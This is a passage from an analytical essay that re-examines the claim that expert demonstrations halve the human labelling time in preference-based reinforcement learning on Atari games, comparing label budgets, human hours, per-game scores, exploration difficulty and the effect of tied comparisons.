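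after $n$ labels. It scores 50 with 1,700 labels, 80 with 6,800 and approaches 100 with very many. Suppose that demonstrations let the agent reach every score with exactly half the labels, so that its score is $S(2n)$, and that they take 84 minutes, as in Q\*bert.

| Labels without demonstrations | Human hours | Score without demonstrations | Score with demonstrations and the same labels | Score with demonstrations in the same hours |
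|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,133 | 1.5 | 40 | 57 | 9 |
| 1,700 | 2.3 | 50 | 67 | 43 |
| 3,400 | 4.5 | 67 | 80 | 73 |
| 6,800 | 9.1 | 80 | 89 | 87 |

Measured in labels for equal score, the label saving is 50% everywhere, by construction. At equal labels, demonstrations raise the score by 43% on the shortest schedule but by only 11% on the full one, because the curve flattens. In equal human hours, they help on the two longer schedules and hurt on the two shorter ones. With an hour and a half in total, the expert's play leaves less than seven minutes for labelling, enough for 85 labels. (The example is too harsh at this point, since a real agent would learn something from the recordings alone.)

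The net saving changes in the same way. Demonstrations cut the human time needed to reach a score of 80 from 9.1 hours to 5.9, a saving of 35% instead of 50%, but they raise the time needed to reach a score of 50 from 2.3 hours to 2.5. When demonstrations halve the number of labels, they save time only if the agent would otherwise need more than twice as many labels as a person could give in the time spent recording the demonstrations. That threshold is about 2,100 labels for recordings as long as Q\*bert's and about 290 for recordings as long as Breakout's.

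The appropriate measure depends on whether good recordings of demonstrations already exist. If they do, as they did for Ibarz and colleagues, only the labels matter, because the work of recording is already done. Someone who has to pay for both should compare hours or, preferably, money. In the main text, under the heading "Use of human time", Ibarz and colleagues plot performance against the number of labels alone. The appendix adds the demonstration time for each game.

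The choice of schedules also limits which savings an experiment can find. An experiment with only four budgets can show an agent with demonstrations matching a full-schedule agent's score at 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels, which are savings of 50%, 75% and 83%. Estimating any saving in between requires interpolating between noisy scores. Because 50% is the smallest saving that a comparison with the full schedule can show directly, a reported saving of "half" is less precise than it sounds.

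### Budgets tuned to the method

Many researchers set labelling budgets without starting from human time. In their 2025 paper on mixed demonstrations, Brown and colleagues compared several learning methods to see which makes the best use of feedback. Every method fails with very little feedback and succeeds with a great deal, so neither budget would reveal a difference. They therefore first looked for the number of comparisons, or of demonstrations, with which their own method, LEOPARD, performs "moderately well, but not excellently" in each environment. For experiments that combined comparisons and demonstrations, they used half of each amount.

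This is a good way to compare algorithms, but it equates amounts of the two kinds of feedback without considering how much human time each takes. Suppose that 1,000 comparisons or 10 demonstrations each give a moderate result. The mixed condition then gets 500 comparisons and 5 demonstrations, as though one demonstration took as long as 100 comparisons. If a demonstration actually takes as long as 20 comparisons, the mixed condition uses less human time than comparisons alone. If it takes as long as 500, the mixed condition uses far more. Brown and colleagues generated all their feedback with programs, so they had no human time to measure. Their results can show that one method beats another on the same data, but not that a mixture saves work.

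Another option is to count each demonstration and each preference label equally against the budget. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, did this for language models, where a demonstration is a model answer to a prompt and a preference label is a choice between two answers. They fixed the total number of examples, from 100 to 20,000, and varied the share of demonstrations. Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best mix contained a growing share of preference labels. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

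They then varied the price of a demonstration from ten times that of a preference label to a fifth of it. In most cases, it was still best to spend more on preferences after some initial demonstrations. Spending more of the budget on demonstrations was best only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preferences. For human work, Raghavendra and colleagues cite prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written answer and $0.67 for a preference, so the two cost about the same. In the Atari study, one recorded game takes as much time as 16 to 210 labels, so the best split for language models doesn't apply to games.

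### What a label costs elsewhere

The Atari rate of 750 labels an hour is unusually high. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to train reward models for language models, annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to compare each pair of answers. At those speeds, 6,800 labels would take between 19 and 567 hours. Each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70, whereas Christiano and colleagues estimated that they had paid less than a cent per label. At the higher prices, a demonstration that replaces even a few labels can be worthwhile, provided that the cost of demonstrations hasn't risen by the same factor.

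Even within reinforcement learning, label counts are comparable only if labellers answer similar questions. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as an earlier project by Akrour and colleagues, but used less than ten times as much human time. Their labellers compared clips of a second or two, while those in the earlier project compared whole trajectories.

Whether a budget is counted in examples or in dollars can decide which kind of data looks better. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared preference data from people with preference data from a language model. It gave both the same amount of money, whereas earlier studies had usually given both the same number of examples. It put a human example at $1.30 and a synthetic one at one or two cents, so $1,000 could buy 769 human examples or well over 50,000 synthetic ones.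 The synthetic data did at least as well as the human data at every budget where the study tested both. Human data caught up on one of the two tasks, for two of three models, but only with 10,000 examples, which cost $13,000.

Banerjee and colleagues estimated the price of human data from the total bill for one earlier data collection, then applied it to datasets that other people had gathered in different ways. But their price for human data is around a hundred times that of synthetic data, so synthetic data would still be far cheaper even if the estimate had a large error.

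### Letting the system choose by price

If each kind of feedback has a price, a system can decide during training which kind to request next. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, built such a system for robots. It can ask a person to demonstrate a task, to correct a movement, to choose between two movements or to rate one movement as good or bad. For each kind, the system finds the best question it could ask and calculates the expected information gain, meaning how much the answer should narrow down the possible reward functions on average. It then requests the kind of feedback with the highest value of

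$$\frac{\text{expected information gain}}{\ln(\text{cost})}.$$

In the experiments, a demonstration costs 20, a correction 15, a comparison 10 and a rating 5. When all types of feedback were given the same cost, the system requested a demonstration first in all three simulated tasks that allowed one, and then mostly comparisons. This agrees with a theorem in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) that demonstrations followed by well-chosen comparisons yield at least as much information as the reverse order. When the different costs were applied, the system switched many of its requests to ratings, which cost the least.

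The logarithm considerably weakens the effect of the costs. A demonstration has a cost of 20 and a comparison 10, but ln 20 is only 1.3 times ln 10, so the system chooses the demonstration once its expected information is 30% higher. The result also depends on the unit. If the costs were in minutes, converting them to seconds would make them 1,200 and 600, and the demonstration would need only 11% more information. Dividing information by the cost itself would avoid this problem. Fitzgerald and colleagues present their costs as examples and tested the system only with a simulated teacher who always gives the best possible answer, so the experiments show that costs change the system's choice but not which costs are right.

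In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let the person do a task instead of teaching it, an option absent from the Atari studies. Their planner considers the whole series of upcoming tasks when choosing which skills the person should teach. It counts the person's own work on a task as 80 units and a question about how they would like it done as 20. A lesson counts as anywhere from 50 units for an experienced teacher to 200 for a novice.

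In a simulated world with 15 objects to deliver, the planner requested 4.4 lessons on average when each lesson had a cost of 50, and left 2.4 deliveries to the person. At a cost of 200, it requested only 0.4 lessons and left 13.2 deliveries to the person. A simpler method, which asks for a lesson whenever the robot is unsure, requested 6.9 lessons in both cases. Its total cost matched the planner's when lessons cost 50 but was 43% higher when they cost 200. So the same demonstration can be worth requesting from one teacher but not from another, and a conversion based on playing time alone would miss this difference.

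The planner also takes failed lessons into account. In one simulated task, the mugs were too wide for the robot's gripper, so no demonstration could teach it to pick them up. After a failure, the planner lowered its estimate of success and assigned the remaining mugs to the person. In a similar case with a real robot, a competing method kept requesting the same lesson. These failed lessons are similar to the discarded demonstrations that the Atari accounts leave out.

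All these figures for effort are the researchers' own assumptions. Measuring effort instead would require deciding what to count, and time is only one option. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that researchers of human-robot collaboration measure feedback by the number of answers, the time per question or the mental load on the person. These measures can give different results. Vats and colleagues cite a finding by Racca and colleagues that systems which pick the most informative questions can tire people more, because such questions are hard and jump from one context to another. A method that needs fewer labels may therefore save less effort than the count suggests.

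Physical effort can also matter. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared two separate groups of 12 people, one answering comparisons and the other demonstrating corrections by moving a robot's arm by hand. The average rating for physical demand was 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the demonstrations, and there was no sign that comparisons were more mentally tiring. The groups were small and their tasks differed in more than the type of feedback, but the gap is large. Playing an Atari game is much less strenuous than moving a robot arm, so hours are a more reasonable measure there.

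## How much labelling did demonstrations save in the Atari experiments?

Ibarz and colleagues claim that demonstrations typically halve the human time. They do not explain how they arrived at this figure or give ratios for individual games, but their published scores allow a rough check. Demonstrations saved a lot of labelling in four of the nine games and little or none in the other five, so half is a poor estimate of the saving in any particular game.

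### The design

For each game, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents in four main ways:

- The imitation baseline learns from the demonstrations and gets no labels.
- The no-demonstration baseline is a deep Q-learning agent that learns only from labels.
- A third agent learns from both.
- A fourth learns from both and also gets the automatic labels, which rank demonstration clips above the agent's early clips.

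The last three trained under all four label schedules, from 1,133 labels to 6,800, and each of their runs lasted 50 million steps. There were 13 conditions per game with three runs each, or about 350 runs in total. The synthetic oracle answered the comparisons in these runs. Some smaller experiments used human annotators or fewer demonstrations.

Six of the nine games come from the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues. Ibarz and colleagues dropped that study's seventh game, Space Invaders, because they had no demonstrations for it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these are very hard to explore without demonstrations. So for a third of the games, there was good reason beforehand to expect demonstrations to help. Choosing these games was a sensible way to test whether demonstrations help with exploration, but it makes "typically" hard to interpret, since a different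 choice of games would have given a different typical result.

Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the game scores before combining them, because scores in different games differ by factors of thousands. In each game, 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best score that any setup reached on any schedule. If random play earned 200 points and the best agent 14,200, an agent with 7,200 points would get 0.5. A 1 can therefore mean very different levels of play in different games. In Pong it is close to a perfect game. In Seaquest, the agents in the study's tables scored between 500 and 1,000, while the same algorithm trained on the real score reached 12,400.

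Comparison with the imitation baseline shows that demonstrations could not replace all of the labels. According to the results section, agents trained with both demonstrations and labels beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six games they did so even on the shortest schedule. (The abstract reports seven wins instead of eight.)

### The aggregate result

The best evidence that demonstrations halved the labelling needed comes from all nine games taken together. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 ordinary labels, the agent's lowest rescaled score in any game was higher than the median score across games for the baseline, which had 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

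This is an impressive result, but it compares one game with another. In an invented example with three games, the baseline scores 0, 0.3 and 1 with the full label schedule, while the agent with demonstrations and half the labels scores 0.9, 0.35 and 0.4. The agent's worst score (0.35) beats the baseline's median (0.3), as in the Atari study, but only the first game's score improves much, and the third's falls by more than half.

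The comparison implies that in at least five of the nine games, the agent with demonstrations scored higher than the baseline while using half as many labels. The baseline's median is its fifth-highest score, so it scored no more than the median in at least five games, and the agent with demonstrations scored above that median even in its worst game. In up to four games, half the labels may not have been enough. The comparison also doesn't show whether the five games needed half as many labels or far fewer.

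The choice of games made the baseline's median easier to beat. Three of the nine games were added for their difficulty, and they were probably the baseline's three worst. If so, its median game was the second worst of the other six.

Medians over a few runs are also unreliable. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see how much the median score varied. It varied so much that the published scores probably put two of the five algorithms in the wrong order. They concluded that estimating a median with reasonable certainty takes 50 to 100 runs, far more than most projects can run. Their agents trained for only 100,000 steps, so the exact numbers don't carry over to the 2018 study, which had longer runs but fewer games.

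With only three runs, the mean score for a single game is very uncertain. If scores are normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side, so a moderate difference between two setups can easily be due to chance.

However, the median does not show how badly the baseline did in its worst games. Agarwal and colleagues point out that scores of zero on nearly half of the tasks would not change a median. The baseline made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, but its median would have been the same if it had scored just below the median in both. The aggregate comparison therefore understates the benefit of demonstrations in those two games.

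The appendix bears more directly on the claim about human time. For each game, Ibarz and colleagues plot the best score that any agent reached within a given number of hours, with one line for agents with demonstrations and one for agents without. However, the line for demonstrations uses the best result from several setups, while the other line uses only one setup. Even if demonstrations made no difference and scores varied only by chance, the best of eight results (two setups with four schedules each) would lie on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for the best of four (one setup). This gives demonstrations a small unfair advantage, which matters little in Montezuma's Revenge but could matter in games where the two lines are close.

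### Savings in individual games

Ibarz and colleagues published average scores for the no-demonstration baseline in six games. The table compares these scores with those of the agent that had demonstrations, automatic labels and the full schedule.

| Game | No demonstrations, 3,400 labels | No demonstrations, 6,800 labels | Demonstrations, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
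| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 500 |

With the full schedule, the agent with demonstrations scored clearly higher than the one without them only in Q\*bert. It scored modestly higher in BeamRider, the same in Pong, and lower in the other three games.

The first two columns also show a problem with measuring savings against the full schedule. In BeamRider, Pong and Q\*bert, the baseline did at least as well with 3,400 labels as with 6,800, so halving the labels required no demonstrations. If an agent with demonstrations and 3,400 labels matches the full-schedule baseline in these games, the demonstrations may have contributed nothing. A fair test would compare the agent's label count with the smallest number of labels the baseline needs to reach the same score.

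Q\*bert shows the largest saving that can be expressed as a ratio. With demonstrations, the agent scored higher on the shortest schedule than the baseline did on the full one, so it needed at most a sixth of the labels. Counting 84 minutes for recording the demonstrations, human time falls from 9.1 hours to 2.9, a net saving of 68%. But the sixfold figure depends partly on the baseline doing worse with 6,800 labels than with 3,400, and Ibarz and colleagues compare the shortest schedule only with the full one. If their agent also beat the baseline's score of 7,800 with 3,400 labels, the label saving would be at least threefold and the net saving 36%.

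No ratio can be calculated for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because the baseline made no progress on any schedule. The agent with demonstrations and the full schedule scored 3,000 and 52,000 respectively. Hero is similar, because extra labels did not help the baseline, while the agent with demonstrations reached 35,000. Demonstrations saved more than 6,800 labels in these games only if some larger number of labels would have worked without them, and perhaps no number would have.

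Ibarz and colleagues report no significant benefit from demonstrations in the other five games. They describe demonstrations as harmful in Enduro and possibly in Seaquest. In Pong, the agent needs few synthetic labels with or without demonstrations, and scores in Breakout vary too much between runs to show a clear trend.

| Game | Label saving from demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | No ratio: the baseline never progresses |
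| Hero | No ratio: more labels do not help the baseline |
| Q\*bert | At least sixfold against the full schedule |
| BeamRider, Breakout, Pong | No significant saving |
| Seaquest | None, possibly a loss |
| Enduro | A loss |

None of these games clearly shows a saving of about half. In a ranking of the nine games by label saving, the first four have very large savings, and the fifth, which is the median, is a game where Ibarz and colleagues found no significant benefit. Yet the aggregate result implies that at least five games did better with demonstrations and half the labels than the baseline did with all the labels. So at least one game must have had an advantage too small or too noisy to count as significant. BeamRider is a plausible candidate, and the baseline also improved there when its labels were halved.

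Whether demonstrations "typically" halve the labels therefore depends on a game in which the difference may be noise. So does Ibarz and colleagues' statement that a majority of games benefit from demonstrations on every schedule. Only four of the nine games show a significant benefit, so a majority has to include at least one game without one.

Demonstrations were indispensable in some games and of little use in others. The savings can't be meaningfully averaged, because three of them have no finite value. Rohin Shah drew a similar conclusion about demonstrations in the Alignment Newsletter in 2018, writing that near-optimal ones help a great deal, while poor ones do harm because they override better information from the comparisons.

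### What half the labels would save in hours

Halving the labels of the full schedule cuts the labelling time from 9.1 hours to 4.5, but recording the demonstrations adds between 12 minutes (Breakout) and 84 minutes (Q\*bert). The total is 4.7 to 5.9 hours, a net saving of 35% to 48%.

It shrinks when the baseline needs fewer labels in the first place:

| Labels without demonstrations | Hours | Half the labels plus 12 minutes of play | Net saving | Half the labels plus 84 minutes of play | Net saving |
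|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,800 | 9.1 | 4.7 hours | 48% | 5.9 hours | 35% |
| 3,400 | 4.5 | 2.5 hours | 46% | 3.7 hours | 19% |
| 1,700 | 2.3 | 1.3 hours | 41% | 2.5 hours | −12% |

Demonstrations have to replace more than half of the labels to halve the total human time, from 9.1 hours to 4.5, because recording them also takes time. The number of labels must fall by 52%, to 3,255, if the recordings are as short as Breakout's, and by 65%, to 2,352, if they are as long as Q\*bert's. The schedule with 3,400 labels is close to 3,255, but no schedule is close to 2,352, so with recordings as long as Q\*bert's the experiments could have shown a saving above or below half, but not exactly half.

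These hours were calculated from an assumed labelling speed. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) uses a more direct method to evaluate a different pair of feedback types, comparisons and a quicker kind of label. The researchers measured how long people took to answer each type of question and plotted performance against total answering time. At 20 minutes, the agents trained on comparisons did considerably better. Plotting performance against the number of questions would have made comparisons look better still, because each one takes longer to answer. Counting only labels in the Atari study similarly favours demonstrations, because it leaves out the time spent giving them.

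### How many demonstrations the agent needed

Shorter recordings than the ones Ibarz and colleagues used can also work. When they repeated the experiment with only 20% of the demonstrations, usually a single recorded game, performance still improved significantly. With 50%, scores were similar to those with the full set, but they mention this result in a footnote and don't give the scores.

This considerably strengthens the case for demonstrations. An average recorded game lasts about two and a half minutes in Private Eye, four in Montezuma's Revenge, seven in Hero and 17 in Q\*bert. Demonstrations helped a great deal in all four games, so even a short recording can be worth making. If half of the recordings work as well as all of them, and they halve the number of labels in the full schedule, the net saving rises from 35–48% to 42–49%.

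With 20% of the demonstrations, the saving would be at least 47% if the number of labels still halved. That is less certain, because Ibarz and colleagues say that performance improved with 20% of the demonstrations, but not that it improved as much as with all of them.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked for an experiment in which people spend the same time on either extra demonstrations or extra labels, to see whether more demonstrations would give a better agent. Ibarz and colleagues did not run this test. But if doubling the demonstrations from half the set to the full set changed little, recording even more would probably have helped little too. Beyond the first few recordings, an hour of labelling therefore looks like the better use of time, at least in games where more labels still improve the agent.

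The benefit of adding demonstrations may level off early partly because of how this system learns. Brown and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on mixed demonstrations, warn that when an agent learns from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, information found only in the demonstrations may go unused. They consider this especially likely when training strongly regularises the reward model, as the Atari system does to prevent overfitting. A system that extracted more from each demonstration might benefit from having more of them.

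### A better agent without demonstrations

So far, the baseline has been a deep Q-learning agent without demonstrations. This is the right comparison for measuring what demonstrations add to this particular system, because it keeps the learning algorithm the same. But someone who wants to save human time can also change the algorithm, and the 2017 system had used a different one. Ibarz and colleagues list its scores in their appendix:

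| Game | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | 2018 system with demonstrations, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 85 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 500 |

In BeamRider, the older A3C agent scored more than twice as much as the 2018 system with demonstrations. Its 3,300 labels took 4.4 hours of human time, compared with 9.8 hours for the 2018 system's labels and demonstrations together. In Q\*bert, the A3C agent came within 7% of the 2018 system's score with 5,500 labels, using 7.3 hours of human time compared with 10.5.

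Q\*bert had the largest measurable saving, but much of the benefit of demonstrations there may have come from making up for a learning algorithm that did badly without them. Demonstrations raised the deep Q-learning agent's score from 5,800 to 14,000 on the full schedule. An A3C agent scored 13,000 with fewer labels and no demonstrations.

The comparison with A3C also has weaknesses. With 3,300 labels, A3C scored only 5,000 in Q\*bert, less than the deep Q-learning baseline scored with about as many labels, so A3C's advantage in that game appears only with the larger label budget. A3C also failed completely in Enduro and did poorly in Breakout. Neither algorithm is the better baseline in every game, and nobody could have known in advance which to choose for a given game.

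The two systems also differed in other ways. Christiano and colleagues used three reward models to choose the comparisons and trained them on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would carry enough weight, whereas the 2018 system keeps every label. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the different scores to the learning algorithm, but they did not change one component at a time. The source of the labels does seem to be the same. The A3C scores must come from a synthetic oracle, because with human labels the 2017 agent did well in Enduro and never got past the first level of Q\*bert.

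Other methods confirm how strongly the Q\*bert score depends on the system. In 2019, Brown and colleagues ranked 12 poor demonstrations, the best of which scored 800, and trained a reward model on the ranking. Their agent scored 32,346, more than twice the 2018 system's score. Ranking 12 recordings takes at most 66 comparisons. Brown and colleagues contrast this with 3,400 labels for the 2018 system, but according to the appendix of Ibarz and colleagues' paper, that system's scores came from the full schedule of 6,800 labels.

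The 66 rankings didn't replace thousands of labels in every game. The same method lost at Pong and scored zero in Hero, where the 2018 system reached 35,000. Its score in Q\*bert came largely from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. The demonstrations also came from agents trained on the real game score and were ranked by that score, so neither the demonstrations nor the rankings took any human time.

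*Uni-RLHF* (2024), which presents tools and datasets for learning from human feedback, trained agents on a fixed dataset of recorded play, using rewards from a model fitted to 2,000 crowdsourced comparisons per game. The agents scored about 11,300 in Q\*bert, nearly twice as much as the full-schedule baseline of 2018, with less than a third of the labels. In Enduro they scored only about 190, far below that baseline. The use of recorded play makes the comparison uneven, but the results are another reason not to treat the number of labels needed for a given score as a property of the game.

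Researchers still quote the older figure for how many labels learning from comparisons requires. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, a robotics paper from October 2026, puts it at over 5,500 for each Atari agent. That figure is for A3C, and Ibarz and colleagues measured the effect of demonstrations on a different agent, so halving it does not show that an agent with demonstrations needs about 2,750 labels.

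The A3C scores do not change the effect of demonstrations within the 2018 system, but they weaken the broader claim about human time. Changing the algorithm raised the score more than adding demonstrations did in BeamRider, and nearly as much in Q\*bert on the larger budget. Christiano and colleagues did not test A3C on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, the three games in which the baseline fails. A3C would probably have struggled there too, because it also has to find its first rewards by trial and error. For those games, the evidence that demonstrations save labels is still strong, although the number saved is unknown.

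## Which games benefited most, and why?

Demonstrations helped most in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Hero and Q\*bert. They made little difference in BeamRider, Breakout and Pong, lowered the score in Enduro, and may have lowered it in Seaquest. The table shows average scores for the expert who recorded the demonstrations and for agents that learned from the full schedule of 6,800 synthetic labels. The agents with demonstrations also had automatic labels.

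| Game | The player's task | Expert | Agent with demonstrations | Agent without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Explore a pyramid room by room, collecting keys | 33,220 | 3,000 | No progress |
| Private Eye | Drive around a city as a detective, finding clues and stolen goods | 72,415 | 52,000 | No progress |
| Hero | Fly down mine shafts to rescue trapped miners | 71,023 | 35,000 | Not published |
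| Q\*bert | Hop around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours | 89,210 | 14,000 | 5,800 |
| BeamRider | Shoot enemy spaceships and avoid their fire | 16,204 | 4,100 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | Bounce a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks | 38 | 85 | 100 |
| Pong | Play table tennis against the computer | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Seaquest | Shoot fish and submarines, rescue divers and surface for air | 74,374 | 500 | 1,000 |
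| Enduro | Overtake as many cars as possible | 641 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

The expert's skill alone does not predict these gains. The expert scored 15 times as much as the no-demonstration baseline in Q\*bert and 74 times as much in Seaquest, yet demonstrations more than doubled the agent's score in Q\*bert and did not improve it in Seaquest. Demonstrations may also help by taking the agent to parts of the game it would not find alone, or by giving annotators clips that are worth comparing. Each of these explanations fits some games but not others.

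### Exploration

An agent's clips show only the situations it gets into, so annotators cannot teach it about the rest of the game. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore. They called a game easy if an agent can find a high-scoring policy by mostly taking the action it rates highest and occasionally a random one, and hard otherwise. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reproduce the full list in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, with Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Hero and Q\*bert among the hard games and the other five among the easy ones. Researchers still use this classification, and nine of the ten Atari games in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026), including Hero and Q\*bert, come from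 the hard group.

The four games with large gains are therefore the four hard ones. This match is less surprising because Ibarz and colleagues added three of the four for their difficulty. Only Q\*bert tested the link between difficulty and large gains, and a random guess among the six remaining games would have picked it one time in six.

Montezuma's Revenge is hard for an agent to explore without help. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Bellemare and colleagues trained one agent on the game's score alone and gave another a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. After 50 million frames, the agent without the bonus had seen two of the 24 rooms in the first level, and the agent with the bonus had seen 15. An annotator watching the agent trained on score alone would have kept comparing clips from the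 same two rooms, however many labels the schedule allowed.

An experiment without labels can measure how much demonstrations help with exploration itself. Hester and colleagues trained their agents on the real score, using the same recordings and nearly the same learning algorithm. The agents' reward came directly from the points they earned, so demonstrations could not help by improving the labels.

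| Game | Real score, no demonstrations | Real score, demonstrations | Change with the real score | Change with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.1 | 4,638 | From nothing | From nothing |
| Private Eye | 154 | 42,457 | × 275 | From nothing |
| Seaquest | 1,863 | 12,362 | × 6.6 | × 0.5 |
| Hero | 22,290 | 105,929 | × 4.8 | Large, no figure |
| Breakout | 275 | 308 | × 1.1 | × 0.85 |
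| Q\*bert | 20,694 | 21,793 | × 1.05 | × 2.4 |
| BeamRider | 5,401 | 5,173 | × 0.96 | × 1.4 |
| Enduro | 2,200 | 1,930 | × 0.88 | × 0.75 |
| Pong | 17 | 11 | 6 points lower | None |

The changes in score are more comparable between the two studies than the scores themselves. Hester and colleagues compressed large rewards with a logarithm and reported each agent's score from its best stretch of training, while Ibarz and colleagues reported the score at the end of training.

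In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations score almost no points even when they have access to the game score, so exploration is clearly an obstacle. Exploration is also an obstacle in Hero, where demonstrations multiply the score by nearly five.

Better exploration does not explain why demonstrations helped in Q\*bert. An agent trained on the real score does almost as well without them, so it can evidently explore the game on its own. Ostrovski and colleagues also found that a bonus for unfamiliar screens hurt performance in Q\*bert, which is hard to reconcile with a need for more exploration. Yet demonstrations more than doubled the score of the agent that learned from labels, so their benefit must have to do with learning from labels in particular.

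Seaquest is an exception in the opposite direction. It is on the easy list, but demonstrations multiplied the score by more than six when the agent saw the real score, and this benefit disappeared when the agent learned from labels.

How difficult a game is also depends on the agent. Deep Q-learning finds Enduro easy, but Christiano and colleagues' A3C agent learned nothing from synthetic labels in that game, because random driving seldom got it past another car. Demonstrations might well have helped the A3C agent, even though they harmed the Q-learning agent in Enduro.

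An agent that has the score also no longer needs a person to show it how to play the hardest games. Ostrovski and colleagues' bonus raised the score in Private Eye from about 150 to 15,807 without demonstrations, over a third of what Hester and colleagues' agent reached with them. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) describe a program that runs many copies of a game with mostly random actions. It regularly picks the surviving copy with the highest score, or the one with the least familiar screen if scores are equal, and restarts the failed copies from there. A second stage trains an agent on the best trajectories, in effect using them as demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, the resulting agents averaged 196,312 points, nearly six times the human expert's average.

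The search needs the game's score and a simulator that can return to any earlier state. An agent that learns from labels has no score. But Mhammedi and Cohan note that where points are rare, the program mostly picks copies by how unfamiliar their screens are, which requires no score. A similar search could perhaps supply annotators with clips of distant rooms before any expert has recorded a game.

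### Comparisons that end in a tie

Because points are so rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, many comparisons there end in a tie, which the system records as half a vote for each clip. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives the first clip, its loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p).$$

At $p$ = 73%, the loss on a tie is the average of 0.31 and 1.31, or 0.81. It is lowest at $p$ = 50%, where it equals the entropy of the label, $\ln 2$ or 0.693. The loss on a clear preference can fall to about 0.05, the minimum set by the system's allowance for random answers. The average loss is therefore at least 0.693 times the share of ties. If four labels in five are ties, it cannot fall below 0.55, however good the reward model is.

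The floor is a problem only because a useless reward model can reach it. A model that predicts the same reward everywhere gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, which is the best possible prediction for a tie. If all the labels were ties, this model would fit them perfectly, and the agent would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

Informative pairs quickly become scarce as points become rarer. Suppose a share $q$ of clips contains a point, all points are equal, and nothing else affects the oracle's answer. A random pair then gives a clear preference only if exactly one of its clips contains a point, which has probability $2q(1-q)$. Of the first 500 labels, about 160 are clear preferences if a fifth of the clips contain a point, but only about 10 are if one clip in a hundred does. Demonstrations help because an agent that imitates the expert even roughly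 will score more often, which raises $q$.

A moderate number of ties is less of a problem. Christiano and colleagues report that ties never made up a large majority of their data, and they consider ties quite informative when not too common. For example, a tie between two clips that both include scoring can teach the reward model that two different events are worth the same. But their seven games did not include Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

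Ibarz and colleagues compared the reward model's loss with the floor for each game. The loss stayed close to the floor in BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, was 50% to 100% above it in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and was more than four times the floor in Enduro. These differences don't reliably show how useful the learned reward is. In Enduro, points accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point, and the oracle still prefers one of them. The reward model never learns to tell such clips apart, but it learns about important events such as crashes, which is enough for the agent to drive well. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the model fits its labels well, but there is little to learn from many of them.

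Ties help explain why labels alone failed in these two games. They don't explain the gains in Hero and Q\*bert, which Bellemare and colleagues list as games with frequent points. In Q\*bert, the agent may have learned from a reward that only roughly matched the real score. Demonstrations could make up for that by showing the agent good play directly, or by giving the annotator early clips of more competent play to compare. Automatic labels made no significant difference in Q\*bert, so the benefit probably came through the agent's behaviour rather than extra training data for the reward model.

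Informative comparisons can also help when the agent does no exploration. In *OPRIDE* (2026), a simulated robot arm learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and labels on ten pairs of clips. In a task that involved inserting a peg from the side, the average score was 14 with random pairs and 79 with pairs on which plausible reward functions disagreed most about the value of the behaviour. The recordings and the number of labels were the same in both cases. In a button-pressing task, the scores were 77 and 78. As in the Atari games, better comparisons helped a lot in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

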